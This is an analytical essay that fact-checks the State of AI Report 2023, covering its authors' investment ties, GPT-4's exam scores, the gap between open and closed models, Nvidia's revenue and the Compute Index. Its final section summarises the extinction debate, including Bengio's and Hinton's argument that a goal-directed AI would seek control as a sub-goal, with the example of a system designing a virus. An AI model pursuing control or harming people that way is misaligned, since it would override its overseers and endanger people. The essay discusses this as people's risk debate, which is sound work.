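# The State of AI Report 2023: what it said about GPT-4, computing power and AI safety, and how well it holds up

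## What the report is and how it was made

The State of AI Report is a free annual slide deck that covers artificial intelligence research, companies, politics and safety. Two investors, Nathan Benaich and Ian Hogarth, started it in 2018. Benaich runs Air Street Capital, the venture capital firm that publishes the deck and invests in young AI companies. The sixth edition came out on 12 October 2023. It was the first since OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT, and the first without Hogarth, who had left to run a new AI safety unit for the British government.

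The first two editions appeared in June and all later ones in October, according to Benaich's *State of AI Report* reference page. The licence lets anyone reuse the slides with credit. *State of AI Report* (Benaich, 2023) has five parts: 57 slides on research, 51 on industry, 16 on politics, 17 on safety, and one of predictions for the next twelve months. On slide 10, Benaich and his team also grade their predictions from the year before. In a later retrospective on the series, Air Street Press, the firm's publishing arm, explains that the report had no safety part until 2022 because most of the industry took little interest in the subject.

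### The terms a reader met in 2023

Much of the research part covers large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. A developer trains one by splitting a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and having the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more probable.

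This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and developers do it on GPUs, chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. Slide 17 gives an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook, which used 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs to train the largest model in its first LLaMA series. The model has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each GPU processed about 380 tokens a second, for a total of about 778,000 a second. At that rate, the whole run takes about 21 days.

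Benaich measures all other models against GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. GPT-4 accepted images as well as text and could at first take in 8,192 tokens at once, roughly 6,000 English words. OpenAI had tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rank a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. GPT-4 was a closed model, meaning that outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's own service and OpenAI kept its size and training data secret.

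LLaMA was the main counterexample. Meta gave the weights to researchers on request in February 2023, and someone soon leaked them. In July Meta released Llama 2 to nearly everyone, including commercial users, though its licence excluded companies whose products had more than 700 million users. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model and retrain it for other purposes. Such a model is now usually called "open-weight". Benaich and his colleagues mostly write "open source", but they knew the term was disputed. On slide 17 they mention that Meta was criticised for using it, and they use "open(ish)" in the heading of slide 18.

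### Who made the 2023 edition

Four people from Air Street signed the deck. Benaich has a Cambridge doctorate in cancer research. Othmane Sebbouh, a doctoral student in machine learning in Paris, was working on his third edition. Corina Gurau and Alex Chalmers were new. Gurau holds an Oxford doctorate in AI and had been an applied scientist at Wayve, a British self-driving company. Chalmers came from Milltown Partners, a consultancy where he had advised technology companies, including AI labs. In his launch letter in Air Street Press (2023), Benaich thanked the other three and described the team as "one member short" without Hogarth.

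On slide 4, Benaich asks readers to treat the deck as a compilation of "the most interesting things we've seen", and slide 158 has much the same wording. The team gives no rule for including or leaving out a paper, a company or a law. Elsewhere, Air Street Press describes the aim as "opinionated analysis", a practical guide for people too busy to follow every branch of the field. That is a reasonable aim, but it limits what readers can infer from the selection. A topic's absence from the deck is not evidence that little happened there, and a company with two slides didn't necessarily matter twice as much as a company with one. Parts of the deck rest on counting, such as the tallies of chips in research papers and the investment totals, and those need a different kind of check.

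Slide 159 lists 25 people thanked for "critical review". It doesn't give their employers, which slides each person read or what changed as a result. Among them, Alex Kendall ran Wayve, Clement Delangue ran Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, and Karim Beguir ran InstaDeep, an AI company that the vaccine maker BioNTech had just bought. The deck shows all three companies in a good light. Reviewers like these can catch technical mistakes about their own products, and probably did, but Kendall was not the right person to judge whether Wayve deserved two slides. The reviewers also missed a typo on slide 97, which refers to a ruling from the "US District Fort".

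### Hogarth and the UK taskforce

The UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, a press release of 18 June 2023, announced the job that took Hogarth away from the report. He became chair of the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new unit that reported to the Prime Minister and had an initial £100 million of public money. Ministers wanted it to do safety research on the most capable models, and they modelled its loose, fast-moving form on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines. In September a minister told the UK Parliament that the government had renamed the unit the Frontier AI Taskforce on the 7th of that month. Benaich uses the new name.

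Hogarth was also an investor and a founder of the venture firm Plural, so his own holdings were an issue. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that tests of dangerous capabilities had to come from "a neutral third party", since companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". A chair with money in AI companies would have fitted badly with that argument. Tech Monitor reported when he was appointed that he would divest his AI interests.

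By the end of October, when Hogarth (2023) published a second progress report, the unit had tripled its research capacity and had 11 partner organisations. Days later the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute and kept Hogarth as chair. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

Hogarth's departure left the 2023 team with nobody from outside Air Street, whereas from 2018 to 2022 one of the report's two authors had been an outsider. The team also now had to cover a former colleague's work. On slide 123, Benaich and his colleagues disclose the connection by identifying Hogarth as a co-author of the series, and in the next sentence they describe the taskforce as apparently "a world-first".

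### The conflict-of-interest notice

The report gives readers less help in identifying the companies its authors have ties to. In a two-sentence notice on slide 160, the authors declare conflicts of interest as investors or advisers, personally or through funds, in companies whose work they cite. The notice links to Air Street's portfolio page instead of naming the companies, and the slides about individual companies don't mark which ones the authors partly own. The portfolio page also changes, so a reader today sees the current portfolio and has to work out what Air Street held in October 2023.

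That is possible for some companies. The list on Air Street Capital's website in April 2026 includes Synthesia, Wayve, ElevenLabs, Lambda and Crusoe under the heading "pre-Air Street". The heading can't mean that all these investments were made before the firm existed, because ElevenLabs did not exist until 2022, about three years after Benaich founded Air Street. Parsers VC, a website that compiles investors' deals, dates the Synthesia and Wayve deals to March 2022, Adept to May 2022 and Crusoe to October 2022. These dates may be unreliable too, because four other companies share the date 18 March 2022, which looks more like the day the site recorded them than the day of four separate deals. But even if the dates only show when the site recorded the deals, Air Street had the stakes a year before the deck came out.

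Samaya AI, a search company, is a little less certain. UKTN's *Air Street Capital lands £97m for AI fund* (2023) named it in connection with the firm's new fund a month before the report was published, and Air Street lists it among its investments since 2022. The date of the ElevenLabs stake is unclear. In *ElevenLabs and the voice frontier*, Benaich recalls meeting the company's co-founder before its launch, so an early investment is plausible. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024) did not include Air Street when it named the investors in the company's January 2024 funding round.

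| Company | Slides | Treatment in the deck | Air Street's stake in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wayve (self-driving) | 43, 107 | One model "can be a game changer", another generalises impressively | Almost certainly held |
| Synthesia (AI video) | 85, 118 | A full slide on its growth, including use by 44% of the Fortune 100 | Almost certainly held |
| Crusoe (GPU cloud) | 71 | One of three selected Nvidia partners with tens of thousands of GPUs between them | Almost certainly held |
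| Samaya AI (search) | 24 | Co-author of a study of how models handle long inputs | Very likely held |
| Lambda (GPU cloud) | 71 | Sold out of Nvidia's newest chips in just over an hour | A holding by 2026, start unknown |
| ElevenLabs (AI voices) | 10, 84 | Over 2 million users, growing fast | A holding by 2026, start unknown |
| Adept (AI agents) | 146 | Criticised for releasing a model without safety work | Almost certainly held |
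| Photoroom (photo editing) | 93 | Doubled its revenue and users in six months | No sign of a stake |

The last two rows are evidence against simple favouritism. The team plainly criticised Adept, which its own firm, Air Street, had backed. It praised Photoroom, which Air Street probably never backed, since the firm's list of investments includes companies it sold long ago but not Photoroom.

The conflict of interest is hardest to dismiss with Wayve. Air Street owned part of the company, Gurau used to work there, its chief executive reviewed the deck, and Benaich's launch letter again picked out one of its models as a highlight of the year. The two slides on Wayve may still be right, but their adjectives are worth very little as evidence. The numbers on the Synthesia slide need similar care. Its chart of videos made with the service runs from 1 May 2020 to 1 September 2023, and those cut-off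 dates suggest that the figures came straight from the company.

Air Street also took money from staff at several of the labs the report assesses, which the notice on slide 160 does not mention. Five weeks before the report appeared, the firm announced its second fund, of $121 million. Its first had been $17 million, as Kahn (2020) reported in *Twitter and a Supercell billionaire are backing a new A.I.-focused venture capital*. Tech.eu's *Air Street Capital's $121M Fund II backed by Spotify founder* (2023) says the second fund's individual backers came from companies including OpenAI, Google, DeepMind, Hugging Face and Wayve. One was Jeff Dean, Google DeepMind's chief scientist. The backers invested their own money, and the series is independent in the sense Benaich uses, that no AI vendor or lab sponsors it.

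The firm also had a position in the policy debate. In *Entering our second epoch*, its announcement of the same fund on Air Street Press, it promised to keep "pushing back against doomerism and regulatory capture". That position is relevant to how the report covers the dispute over whether AI could cause human extinction. Air Street Capital also says that the research behind the report informs its investments, and its investments probably influence the report too.

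### How readers received it

The series already had a following by 2020, when Kahn wrote in Fortune that many in the field considered it an important barometer. TIME had an article on the 2023 edition ready the day before publication. In that article, *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, Perrigo (2023) called the series "a popular bellwether for the AI industry", summarized the main findings and listed some of the forecasts. He quoted only Benaich, who said that the big technology companies had made a "pretty significant snap back" after a year in which open models had seemed to lead. The trade site IT Brief published an uncritical summary close to Air Street's own wording.

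The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin concluded from the report that language models might be nearing the limits of what they could achieve without a new, still unknown architecture. Benaich never says this. The lawyers inferred it from separate slides: a forecast by the research group Epoch AI that good training text would run out before 2026, the danger that models deteriorate when they train on other models' output, the poor results from training repeatedly on the same text, and the trouble models had with long inputs. These were real research findings or forecasts in 2023, and it was reasonable to try combining them, but the conclusion has not aged well. Benaich's summary of the 2025 edition focuses mainly on models that had learned to reason through more reinforcement learning and had begun to work as scientific collaborators.

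The lawyers' article also shows how people can make errors when they read the summary but not the deck. It says Llama 2 was trained in 21 days, but slide 17 gives that figure for the first LLaMA. It also repeats GPT-4's bar exam scores exactly as Benaich gives them, without checking OpenAI's report.

TIME, IT Brief and Gilbert + Tobin all repeated the report's claims without checking any number against its source or mentioning the authors' investments, as was typical of the coverage. Benaich names The Economist, the Financial Times, Bloomberg and Harvard's Belfer Center among those who have cited the series, but he gives no titles or dates, and his list includes no government document. A citation count would show how widely the report was cited, but not whether anyone had checked it.

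Air Street itself has since added some cautions to the edition's web page, Benaich's *State of AI Report 2023*. The firm warns that a small model which wrote children's stories well, as judged by GPT-4, had not passed any test of broad reasoning. It adds that Nvidia's revenue and Nvidia's share of chips in research papers measure different things, and that an experiment in which ChatGPT sped up writing tasks did not measure the productivity of a whole organisation.

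## How to check its claims about GPT-4, open models and computing power

Most of the research slides name the lab or paper behind a claim, so the simplest check is to open that source, find the same number and see what it measures. This check immediately reveals a mistake on slide 12, which presents GPT-4 as the best model available.

### GPT-4's exam results

Benaich writes that GPT-4 "scores 90%" on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers, against 10% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. These figures are percentiles. OpenAI estimated that GPT-4 did better than about 90% of human test-takers and GPT-3.5 better than about 10%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4 298 points out of 400, or about 75%, and GPT-3.5 213, or about 53%, though the slide makes it seem that GPT-3.5 got almost everything wrong. Human scores bunch together in the middle,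 so an 85-point lead is enough to pass most test-takers.

The percentile is doubtful too. OpenAI gives no source for it, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The researchers who ran the test mention only a chart from a recent sitting, in a footnote. Martínez (2024) found in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that the 90th percentile roughly fits a chart of February results from Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February failed it the previous July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters.

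Against the July candidates, the same score is at about the 68th percentile. Martínez puts it at about the 62nd among first-time takers and between the 45th and 48th among people who passed. GPT-4 did worst on the essays, which are half of the exam. He puts its essay score at about the 15th percentile among those who passed.

His figures are estimates as well. The July chart comes from an Illinois exam similar but not identical to the Uniform Bar Exam, and the last two comparisons assume that scores follow a bell curve. He reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice score but questioned how the essays were graded. The original researchers reject his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* Still, July candidates are a fairer comparison than a group made up mostly of people who had already failed. It is safe to say that GPT-4 passed and beat the typical candidate, since the median score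 in July was about 282.

The slide also calls GPT-4 "the best model across the board", which is nearly right. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, OpenAI reports 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and the gaps on other standard tests are similar. But on the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, GPT-4 scored 30 out of 150 and GPT-3.5 scored 36. On the English literature exam that American high-school students take for college credit, neither model got beyond the 22nd percentile. GPT-4 was also below the 5th percentile in programming contests on the site Codeforces. Benaich picked the exam that made GPT-4 look best, as OpenAI had done in its announcement.

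His claim that GPT-4 is "factually correct 40% more often" holds up better. On its launch page, OpenAI says GPT-4 scored 40% higher than GPT-3.5 on its internal factuality tests, while the technical report gives the gain as 19 percentage points. The two figures are consistent if GPT-3.5 scored about 47% and GPT-4 about 66%. So the slide's wording is correct, but a reader could easily take it for a gain of 40 points, and GPT-4 was still wrong about a third of the time. OpenAI designed the questions to trip models up, so GPT-4 probably made fewer errors in ordinary use. Outsiders could not rerun the tests.

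Benaich also says in the summary on slide 8 that GPT-4 validated the power of RLHF, which tunes a model using human rankings. OpenAI's results support this for the model's behaviour but not for its exam scores. GPT-4 did equally well on the multiple-choice questions before and after the tuning, and according to the launch page, RLHF lowers exam performance unless developers work to prevent it. The tuning produced large gains on TruthfulQA, a public test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

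### The gap between open and closed models

Slide 8 also describes a "capabilities chasm" between closed models and the best open ones. The strongest open-weight model at the time was Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters. On slide 19, Benaich rates it as competitive with ChatGPT on most tasks but far behind in coding. He adds that CodeLLaMa, a version retrained for programming, beat every model except GPT-4 at code. Slide 33 is more cautious, saying that the open coding models match ChatGPT on benchmarks but nobody yet knows how well they do in real work. It lists Unnatural CodeLLaMa as one of two "open alternatives", but also says Meta never released it.

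Describing Llama 2 as "competitive with ChatGPT" was probably too generous. In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis compared the two generations of models on four benchmarks, setting the best result of the period on each to 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a version of the model behind ChatGPT, averaged 75.7 and Llama 2 averaged 39.9. Other tests might show a smaller gap, but these results are hard to reconcile with a near tie. They suggest that Llama 2 was well behind GPT-3.5 as well as GPT-4.

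One shortcut for open developers was to train a small model on the answers of a stronger closed one. Slide 14 summarises a study of this approach by researchers at Berkeley. The small models picked up the stronger model's style but often got the facts wrong. At a fixed model size, more imitation data made the output worse, though larger models did benefit from such data. The researchers concluded that open developers should focus on better initial training. The slide's heading, "RLHF is still king", is based on Meta's Llama 2 paper, not the Berkeley study.

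OpenAI's secrecy was another obstacle. On slide 16, Benaich accurately quotes the passage of its report in which OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. He therefore relies on rumour elsewhere for the model's size and its reported 13 trillion training tokens. But he exaggerates when he writes that the report "didn't disclose any useful information for AI researchers". It shows that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final training error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. Researchers couldn't copy the method from that description, but they could learn from it that such forecasts were possible.

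The gap then narrowed faster than "chasm" suggests. By the 2024 edition, Benaich thought Meta had closed it with Llama 3.1 405B, released that July. SemiAnalysis's scores still show a gap. Llama 3.1 405B got 86 on the same kind of scale, finally passing GPT-3.5 Turbo, while OpenAI's newer GPT-4o got 95.5. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reached 94.1 with its V3 model. A month later it released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of the research group's findings, describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

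Since then, researchers have mostly measured the gap in time, by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the gap in days. Epoch AI uses an index that combines many benchmarks. Some estimates cover a single skill. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one for hacking, from the British institute that grew out of Hogarth's taskforce.

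| Date of estimate | Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| August 2026 | UK institute, in Semafor | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
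| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro comes from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka puts Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, 177 days behind. When Kimi appeared in October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had scored it at 55. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while three other leading closed models scored 53. Moonshot had not yet published the weights but promised them within two weeks.

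These numbers are less precise than they look. In Epoch AI's index, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months before. But Kimi K2.6's uncertainty range of 148 to 159 includes the 158.2 scored by OpenAI's standard GPT-5.5, released the same month. Benchmarks may also overstate how good open models are. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts them 6 to 18 months behind and says they always have been. When progress is fast, even a short delay can mean a large difference in ability. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap of early 2026 to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

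The chasm was a fair description of October 2023, but it closed within about 18 months. Benaich was right that open models would gain momentum, though the leading developers changed. He names no Chinese model developers on slide 18, but the strongest open-weight models in 2026 are Chinese. Meta, whose Llama models started the competition among open models, offered its Muse Spark model in April 2026 only through its own service.

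### Nvidia's results and the shortage of GPUs

The industry slides need a different kind of check, because many of their figures come from company accounts. On slide 70, Benaich gives Nvidia's data-centre revenue for "Q2 '23" as $10.32 billion, up 171% from a year earlier. Both figures match the results that Nvidia (2023) announced in August, but the label differs from Nvidia's own. Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so the company calls the quarter that ended on 30 July 2023 the second quarter of fiscal 2024. A reader who looks up the second quarter of fiscal 2023 will find the results for summer 2022, when data-centre revenue was about $3.8 billion.

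The next sentence on the slide contains a more serious error. Benaich writes that Nvidia's shares did badly in 2022 "even though" annual revenue was $27 billion, up 61.4%. But in the year to January 2023, which covers almost all of 2022, Nvidia's revenue was $26.97 billion, flat on the year before. The 61.4% growth came in the previous financial year. The shares' poor performance was therefore not surprising, especially as revenue in the final quarter was 21% lower than a year earlier.

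The slide's larger point, that demand for AI had transformed Nvidia's business, has held up very well. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $62.3 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026, six times the figure that Benaich called a blowout.

Buyers could not get enough chips in 2023. Slide 71 covers companies that rent out GPUs, including Lambda, which offered at least $100 million worth of H100s, Nvidia's newest chip, and sold out in just over an hour. CoreWeave had no capacity left for the rest of the year. Claims like these usually come from the sellers, who gain when customers fear missing out, and Air Street had a stake in a third company on the slide, Crusoe. But some evidence comes from buyers. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, it warned its paying subscribers that it expected to be "severely capacity constrained".

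Slide 117 covers how companies paid for computing power. Investors had put $18 billion into generative AI companies during 2023, and developers of large models spent much of what they raised on renting GPUs, in effect selling shares to pay for computing. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion instead, and Benaich suggests that the trend of funding computing by selling shares "might finally see a break".

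The comparison is loose because CoreWeave owns its GPUs and rents them out, which gives lenders something to claim if it fails to pay. A company that rents GPUs to train a model doesn't own the chips and has little income at first. CoreWeave's loan showed that lenders would finance GPUs, but not that a developer like Anthropic could stop selling shares to raise money. Benaich later made a formal prediction about funds that lend money for GPUs.

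### The Compute Index

The deck's own data on computing power come from the Compute Index, which Air Street launched with the 2022 edition. One of its two measures counts the GPUs in large clusters, listed by owner. The other, compiled by the search company Zeta Alpha, counts the openly available AI papers that name a particular chip.

The paper count is behind the heading of slide 76, that Nvidia's chips "are used 19x more in AI research papers than all alternative chips combined". A ratio of 19 to 1 means that Nvidia had 19 of every 20 mentions, or 95%. The slide gives two more ratios. Nvidia's chips appeared 31 times as often as FPGAs, whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, and 150 times as often as TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Together the three ratios show how little is left for everyone else:

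1/19 − 1/31 − 1/150 ≈ 1/73

For every 1,000 mentions of Nvidia, there were about 53 of its rivals combined: 32 of FPGAs, 7 of TPUs and 14 of everything else, including all chip start-ups. The slide's ratios are rounded, so the figure of 14 could be off by 10% or 15%.

Counting papers doesn't measure how much computing power each chip supplies. In the same sum, FPGAs had almost five times as many mentions as TPUs, although Google trains its largest models on TPUs. A student's paper that used one GPU counts as much as a paper about a model trained on thousands, and companies that publish nothing aren't counted. Papers that use a rented model often don't name a chip. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) accepts most of these criticisms and calls paper citations a poor measure of what closed labs use. It also notes that papers on start-ups' chips often have co-authors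 from the company that makes the chip.

Later figures show that counting chip mentions in papers can overstate Nvidia's lead. Air Street Press projects 49,339 mentions for 2026, 91% of them for Nvidia. That is about 10 to 1, down from 19 to 1, though the two tallies may not cover the same rivals. Yet Nvidia supplies only a little over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the United Nations University. The gap is even wider for OpenAI's orders, with at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and almost 19 gigawatts from other suppliers listed in State of AI Report's *Compute Index* by October 2026. Many of these deals set upper limits that may never be reached. Still, the paper count is good evidence of which chips academics use, but weak evidence of what the leading labs use.

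The cluster count does cover companies, but only those whose numbers are known. On slide 75, Benaich says he understands that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have "significant capacity" in H100s, but he gives no figure for any of them. Omitting the figures is more honest than guessing, and the current edition of the index has a rule against inventing GPU counts, set out in State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*. But the omissions undermine any ranking. Slide 80 shows Tesla, with a new cluster of 10,000 H100s, moving towards the world's top five, which nobody could identify without numbers for some of the largest buyers.

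Readers can now test a forecast on slide 77. Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2017, was still the one papers named most often in 2023. Benaich inferred that its successor, the A100, released in 2020, could peak in 2026, when the V100 would reach its low point. He had only one earlier chip to go on, and the slide is inconsistent, because its heading gives five years from launch to peak, which would put the A100's peak in 2025.

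Even so, the forecast for the A100 looks good. Air Street Press projects 15,327 mentions of the chip in 2026, a rise of 0.4%, or about 60 papers, while mentions of the H100 and its close relative the H200 have more than doubled, to 9,823. Mentions of the A100 have clearly stopped growing, but the peak year could be either 2025 or 2026, because the projection uses counts only up to June and could easily be off by more than 60 papers. The A100's share of all Nvidia mentions has already fallen, from about 38% to 34%. The forecast for the V100 has done less well. Its mentions fell by 34% in 2026, so they have probably not reached their low point.

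Total computing power, which neither part of the index measures, has grown much faster than the number of papers. UNU reports that it has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. UNU also counts more than 5,400 data centres in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country. The shortage has continued despite this growth. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that the largest cloud companies had quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4 came out, and that demand for tokens still appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

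## How to judge its account of the AI safety debate

The safety slides contain few figures to look up, so checking them mostly means comparing Benaich's summaries with what people on each side wrote. Benaich also made a small error in one of the two launch texts, where he advertised "a new Safety section". The series had included a safety section since 2022, and slide 13 of the deck refers readers to it.

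On slide 139, Benaich advises readers to take the whole section "with a grain of salt", because experts disagree about how large the risks are and when they might arrive. The advice is sound if readers also apply it to forecasts that nothing will go wrong.

### The people who feared extinction

The worried camp's best-known text is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, argued that companies were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control. It asked them to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking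 of large computing clusters and liability for harm. Benaich leaves these demands out on slide 141, so the letter seems to be only about giving safety research time to catch up.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who signed the letter, made the fuller argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so a machine could in principle be as intelligent as a person. Such a machine would overtake people, because computers can copy themselves, pool what each copy learns and read far more than any human. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. A system with a goal has to form sub-goals, and gaining control over its surroundings helps with almost any goal. The system could therefore do enormous harm without anyone intending it. Bengio's example is a system told to fix climate change that designs a virus, because people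 are the main obstacle.

Bengio claims only that catastrophe could follow. He says that no system this dangerous exists yet and that language models have little agency of their own. His weakest assumption is that nobody will have learned to align such systems (make them do what people intend) by the time they arrive. He replies that no reliable method exists so far, and that even a slight mismatch between what a system does and what people intend becomes dangerous when the system is much more powerful than the people around it.

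Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, made the same point about sub-goals in May 2023. Brown quotes him in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* as saying that a system would soon realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal". Hinton thought it might be rational to stop developing AI but did not expect anyone to do so, and he had not signed the pause letter, as Fortune (2023) reported. Slide 141 summarises both men's views accurately.

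The report is less reliable on the third text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence published on 30 May. The statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Goudarzi (2023), more than 350 people signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Benaich calls it "milder" than the pause letter. It asks for less, but it names extinction, a word that does not appear in the text of the pause letter. He adds that the heads of the labs signed because of "growing community pressure", which may be right, but he gives no evidence for it.

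### Who signed the pause letter

Benaich says that "30,000 researchers and industry figures" signed the pause letter. The number is right, but the description is wrong because any member of the public can sign. The Future of Life Institute's page for the letter shows 31,810 signatures above a form for adding a name. The slide's wording is close to that of a press release the institute published three weeks earlier, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), which mentions "experts, researchers, industry figures and other leaders". *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), also written for the institute, more carefully describes the 30,000 as "individuals, including" experts and executives.

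The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), dated 31 March, says that over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors had signed. Together they would make up about a tenth of the final total. More of both probably signed later, and many researchers are not professors, so the true share of experts was likely higher. These figures are themselves doubtful, because Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* put the total at just over 1,800 signatures on the same day.

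Some of the early names on the open letter were fake, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a leading sceptic, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then tightened its checks, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list. The organisers of the extinction statement were stricter and confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

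People who really signed the letter did not necessarily fear extinction either. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023), received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and most did not foresee an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". The respondents did agree that companies were moving too fast. The sample is small and self-selected, as Struckman and Kupiec admit, but the findings are a good reason to doubt slide 141's picture of the letter as the main event in a rally of "senior AI figures" to the cause of existential risk.

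### The sceptics and the critics of present harms

Slide 142 gives the other side, with a sentence or two for each critic. François Chollet, a Google researcher, said that no existing model or technique could threaten humanity with extinction, however far one extrapolated its growth. LeCun argued that nobody had a basic design for a machine even as intelligent as a dog, so it was too early to discuss how to make one safe. He was blunter in TIME's profile *Yann LeCun*, where he called existential fears "preposterous". Joelle Pineau, another senior figure at Meta, objected to putting "an infinite cost" on extinction, because any chance of an infinite loss, however tiny, would outweigh everything else and make rational discussion of other outcomes impossible.

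In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen asked what the testable hypothesis was and what would falsify it. He also argued that software has no evolved drive to survive and so no reason to turn on people. The slide omits this second argument, which addresses the main point of dispute. Hinton and Bengio argue that a system would seek control even without an evolved drive, because control is useful for whatever goal people had given it.

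The demand for a testable hypothesis is fair, and Bengio partly met it. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* breaks the risk into separate statements that a reader can accept or reject one by one. The first is that within ten years people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford, which will be proved wrong if it hasn't happened by then. Later ones concern whether someone would then give such a system a catastrophic goal, or make it autonomous and badly misaligned. Nobody can safely test the final step to catastrophe. Pineau's objection works against anyone who treats extinction as infinitely bad, but the 22-word statement only ranks the risk of extinction with pandemics and nuclear war. Chollet's claim is itself a forecast about the far future, so it deserves the same skepticism as Bengio's.

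The slide's biggest fault is in how it groups people. Its last bullet covers the researchers who wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of large language models. The pause letter cited that paper first among its sources, and the researchers objected. Their reply, *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, was published by DAIR, the research institute that co-author Timnit Gebru founded. It argues that the harms of AI are already here and come from "the acts of people and corporations". PC Gamer quotes its list of harms: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. The statement also rejects the idea that society must adapt to a future that technology has already settled, arguing that companies choose to race for profit and that regulators can hold them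 to account.

Benaich reports the list fairly, though he changes "data theft" to "copyright violation". But he puts these authors under the heading "the sceptics hitting back", next to Andreessen, who wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could. They shared almost nothing with him except a dislike of the letter. An essay published the same month in Schneier on Security (2023) describes the camps better. It separates them by vocabulary, with some people talking about safety and others about ethics, security or economics.

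The slide also mentions doubts about the worried camp's motives without explaining them. Elon Musk signed the letter, and his foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, its largest listed donation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. Musk then launched an AI company, xAI. Benaich reports the launch on slide 135 but doesn't mention that Musk had just called for a pause.

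Still, the account is more even-handed than Air Street's promise to push back against "doomerism" might suggest. The report gives each side about the same space and states the worried side's central argument in a way that Bengio and Hinton would probably accept.

### Whether existential risk crowded out other harms

The researchers behind Stochastic Parrots warned that fantasies of an AI utopia or apocalypse were a dangerous distraction, in a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted the day it appeared. In its answers to critics, the Future of Life Institute listed discrimination, misinformation and job losses among its own concerns and said people could work on both kinds of risk. Talk of extinction could still draw attention away from other harms, even if the institute cares about both.

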